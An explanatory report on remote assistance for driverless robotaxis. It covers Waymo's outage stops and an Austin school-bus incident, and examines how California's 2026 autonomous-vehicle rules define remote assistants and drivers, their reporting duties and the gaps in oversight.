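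According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote assistants who handle each car separately may struggle with this, because the cars have to move in the right order.

The outage counts against Waymo on the second test, even though the connection apparently worked. The failure was in answering the cars' requests. The cars stopped without crashing, as the companies promise, but some obstructed emergency crews. Waymo told the commission that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed" in such cases. Eighteen days later, it told Markey that a car keeps making its own decisions after sending a request, and did not mention waiting. Both statements can be true if the procedure depends on the type of request.

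Waymo has since changed the procedure. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. If its cars can cross dark junctions safely without them, many of the December requests were unnecessary, and the precaution caused much of the obstruction.

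### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest official record of a remote assistant's mistake is the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and there was no crash.

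The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, but the car was stationary and moved after receiving the answer, which is strong evidence that the answer contributed to the violation. The human input also changed the car's plan for the worse.

Markey's office cited the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that cars reject bad advice. That assurance is most convincing for advice about movement, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in a path the assistant suggests. In Austin, the assistant supplied a fact about the scene, which the car had requested because its software was uncertain. When the software can't determine a fact itself, it has little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

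The incident gives less support to Markey's other complaints. His office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant worked in Michigan, not the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus's signals were still active when the car drove off.

In its letter to Markey, sent five weeks after the incident, Waymo withheld all information about events in which remote assistance played a part. Markey had asked about crashes, disengagements and near-misses, so his question may not have covered an illegal pass without a crash anyway.

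The software also had a problem with school buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct it. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. The NTSB's preliminary account describes an assistant's answer only for the 12 January incident, so it is not known how many of the other cars had requested remote assistance before passing a bus.

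## The rules California adopted in April 2026

California was already rewriting its rules when Markey sent his questions. The DMV published a draft in April 2025 and received 80 written comments. Commenters included Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro and Aurora, and San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies commented jointly. The DMV revised the draft twice, and the final version was approved on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee called it the most significant update since driverless permits began in 2018.

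The rules are in two California DMV articles. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the definitions and the testing rules, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles in public use.

### Two jobs instead of one

The rules replace the 2018 term "remote operator" with separate definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers. A remote assistant can provide information or advice, give a vehicle revised goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A broader term, "remote operations support", covers both jobs as well as customer support and dispatching.

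In its final statement of reasons, the California DMV explains that it changed its draft definitions to match SAE's standard after companies complained that they did not fit industry practice. The boundary between the jobs matters more than it did in 2018, because the two now have different entry requirements:

| | Remote assistant (section 227.40) | Remote driver (section 227.38) |
|---|---|---|
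| DMV permit | No | Yes |
| Driver's licence | Valid licence | Valid licence for the type of vehicle, held for three years |
| Driving record | No conditions | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction |
| Training | Training and certification for each type of request | Training and certification for each driving task |
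| Fatigue | No specific rule | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
| Ability to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |

Tesla's staff would be remote drivers under these definitions when they take direct control of a car. Waymo's unused 2 mph tool is harder to classify because a worker prompts the movement, which could count either as real-time driving or as a command that the car carries out. It is also still unclear whether marking a path round an obstacle counts as driving, but the DMV probably regards it as assistance, because its examples of remote driving are all physical controls, such as steering and braking.

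Section 228.06 applies both sets of requirements to deployed fleets, which had no training requirement before. The new rules also come closer to guaranteeing that passengers can talk to a person, which San Francisco's transport agencies wanted in 2018. A passenger vehicle must provide two-way communication with remote staff if a failure endangers anyone or keeps the vehicle from working as intended.

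Assistants and remote drivers must both be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. Cummings had criticised Cruise for lacking such a control. Koopman had proposed requiring a car to wait for a person's approval before moving after a crash, but the rules do not include this requirement.

### Why assistants do not need a permit

The DMV's draft rules would have required a permit for remote assistants too. Companies argued that the permit was meant to give the department oversight of driving records, and that assistants do not drive. The DMV agreed, adding that assistants often join or leave a company, so individual permits would be an unnecessary burden.

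The argument about driving records is fairly convincing. The assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin concerned what the cameras showed, and a clean driving record would not necessarily have prevented it. Training for that type of question is more relevant, and the rules require it. Waymo, the largest operator, already certified its assistants by type of request, so for Waymo this part of the rules mostly turns existing practice into law.

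But the DMV would also have learned from permits how many assistants each company had. Now each company keeps its own list of assistants, with their licence numbers and the requests each may answer. Article 3.8 does require companies with deployment permits to notify the DMV within 10 business days of "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers". Read literally, this covers every new hire and resignation, which is hard to reconcile with the department's concern about staff turnover.

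The California DMV's summary of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), misleadingly refers to "permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants", although only the drivers need permits.

### What companies must tell the DMV

A company that wants to test without a driver or to deploy must now describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the description must cover remote assistance, including what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond and what data they see. It must also give the average and maximum delays between vehicle and assistant (neither Waymo nor Tesla had given Markey a maximum) and describe the tests that show the system works despite those delays.

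The company must also explain how it assigns requests and how it determines how many assistants need to be available at a given time. The rules set no minimum number of assistants and no ratio of assistants to vehicles. A company could satisfy the wording by staffing for the average number of requests or for the busiest hour of the past year.

The company must certify that it continuously monitors the vehicle and the communication link, using a redundant network. It must describe what the vehicle can do if the link weakens or fails, and what each member of staff does after a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. It must also supply photographs of the equipment its remote staff use, such as screens, keyboards, joysticks and steering wheels, and these should make it difficult to describe a remote driving station as one used only for assistance.

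The draft would have required companies to report more about the people who retrieve stopped vehicles, including their number, locations and response times. The California DMV dropped this requirement after companies said the information changes with operational needs. That is a weak reason, because mobile network delays also change constantly, and companies still have to report the average and maximum delay.

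The information can also become outdated. Deployment permits have no expiry date, and a company must update its safety case description only when it applies for certain changes, such as a new service area or type of road. The DMV had proposed that companies report material changes to the safety case within 10 business days, but withdrew the proposal after companies called it unclear and burdensome. A company with a stable service could therefore leave its old figures in place for years unless the department asks for new ones.

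### From disengagements to immobilizations

The DMV has abolished disengagement reports. Companies argued that test drivers often switch the system off for routine or precautionary reasons, and the department concluded that the reports did not give meaningful insight into safety. Aurora also complained that the definition of a disengagement was too broad, and asked for quarterly reports, objective measures and comparisons with human drivers.

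In tests with a driver, companies now report takeovers only when the driver responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This avoids penalising cautious test drivers, but it gives companies more discretion, because they decide what counts as a malfunction. In 2018 the DMV refused to exempt takeovers at roadworks. The new form still lists construction as a possible cause, but a company might now leave out a takeover if it thinks the system was working as designed.

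For driverless vehicles, companies report vehicle immobilizations, which are stops in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Each entry gives the place and time, the number of minutes stopped, what the company tried first and how the vehicle was eventually moved. It also records whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or fire station, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other. Aurora had called "blocking" a subjective trigger, but the DMV kept the question.

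Companies testing driverless vehicles must report every month, starting 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the period ran from the day of approval. Companies with deployed fleets must report every quarter, beginning with the third quarter of 2026. The DMV first proposed monthly reports for them too, but said a quarterly schedule would minimise disruption to existing operations. Waymo therefore reports on its commercial service, which accounts for most of the driverless miles in California, less often than a company testing a small fleet. The quarterly reports still add new information, because companies did not previously have to report disengagements for deployed fleets.

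Companies also have to report their mileage. Dividing miles by immobilizations will show how far the vehicles travel, on average, between stops that need a person to drive or fetch them. This will be a useful measure of autonomy but a poor measure of remote assistance. If a car waits 20 minutes in a traffic lane for an assistant's answer and then drives on, the stop does not count as an immobilization. But the list of ways to move an immobilized vehicle includes a command from a remote assistant, so companies may disagree about whether some stops count.

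Waymo's figures for the San Francisco power outage show how much the 2026 definition of an immobilization could leave out. The company would have had to report at most 64 of the 1,593 long stops, because people retrieved no more cars than that. It would not have had to report the rest, even where a car had been waiting for an assistant.

### Thirty seconds for emergency services

The duties towards police and firefighters come largely from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law. They apply from 1 July 2026 to driverless vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, which include ordinary robotaxis. A company must certify that it has an emergency telephone line and that remote staff pick up within 30 seconds. Officials standing next to the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice device. Staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move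 as the official directs.

In both cases, the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. A long wait on hold, like the one during the San Francisco outage, would fail this standard. Connecting a dispatcher within 30 seconds to someone who then has to look for the right car would arguably fail it too. But the rules do not define situational awareness, and Waymo's assistants do not follow particular cars, so whether Waymo complies will depend largely on how quickly an assistant can find the car and understand what is happening around it.

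Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. That deadline applies to sending the instruction, so a vehicle stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

The DMV's draft had gone further than the law by requiring a manual override that officials could use to move a vehicle. Companies objected that some purpose-built vehicles have no manual controls, and that published instructions could help people misuse the override. The DMV then limited the requirement to vehicles that have an override. If a vehicle doesn't have one, a firefighter who needs it moved depends on remote staff or a tow truck.

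The rules set no similar deadline for answering the vehicles themselves, although a company has to state its response times for remote assistance in its safety case. The 30-second rule should therefore help officials report an obstruction like the one in the outage, but does less to prevent it.

Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review. The officer must record whether the automated system was engaged. But the officer usually couldn't tell whether a remote assistant had given the system a wrong answer, as happened in Austin, so the DMV would have to ask the company.

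### What the rules do not require

The adopted rules do not require companies to report how many assistance sessions take place, how long they last or how often a person's answer changes what a vehicle does, so they leave Markey's main question unanswered.

Section 227.40 also does not require assistants to work in the United States. An assistant needs a valid driver's licence, and the company must record which jurisdiction issued it, but the section does not specify an American one. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines could apparently continue to serve California with local licences. Sobriety was another of Markey's concerns, but the rules include alcohol and drug testing for remote staff only if they remotely drive heavy commercial vehicles.

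Even the information that companies must submit may not become public. They also have to give the DMV a copy with confidential business information redacted, and justify the redactions. That copy "may be subject to disclosure" under California's public records law. Waymo, which withheld its staffing ratio from Markey, might well redact its method for deciding how many assistants it needs.

Companies must publish one relevant document, the plan for first responders. It must describe what remote staff do, what services they provide and when they are available, but it does not have to include the number of staff.

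### Cruise under the 2026 rules

Suppose these rules had been in force before 2023 and Cruise had applied for its permits under them. They would have settled only part of the dispute over its remote staff:

| Disputed point | What the DMV would have received | What the public could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 operations workers per vehicle | No figure | No figure |
| One assistant for every 15–20 cars | Cruise's method for setting the number, but not necessarily the ratio | The method, unless redacted |
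| A session every 2.5–5 miles | What triggered sessions and total mileage, but no session count | The same, apart from redactions |
| Cars in session 2–4% of the time | No figure | No figure |
| How often a person changed the car's plan | No figure | No figure |
| Whether staff drove the cars remotely | Permits and descriptions of any remote driving, plus photographs of the equipment | A description of remote roles in the first responder plan, and the rest unless redacted |
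| Long stops in traffic | Place, time and length of stops that met the definition of immobilization | The same, apart from redactions |

The rules would have been most useful for determining whether workers controlled the cars remotely. The DMV could have compared Cruise's denial with the company's filings, and anyone driving the cars remotely would have needed a permit. Reports of immobilizations would also have provided more information about the blocked streets Brooks described, at least when someone had to fetch the car or drive it.

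Neither the department nor the public would have learned whether Vogt was right that many sessions ended before a person looked. The DMV can demand further records through a Request for Information, but only in connection with incidents and safety problems. It could probably have obtained the session logs for a particular crash, but it would have had more difficulty justifying a request for the fleet-wide average.

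### Restrictions and a new law

The 2026 rules also give the DMV more options short of suspending a permit, the step it took with Cruise. It can reduce a company's fleet, restrict its hours, areas or types of road, or require a person in the vehicle. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo from using freeways.

California has since gone beyond the DMV's rules with Senate Bill 1246, which was signed around the start of October 2026 and takes effect in 2028. The law covers remote staff, local technicians and fines.
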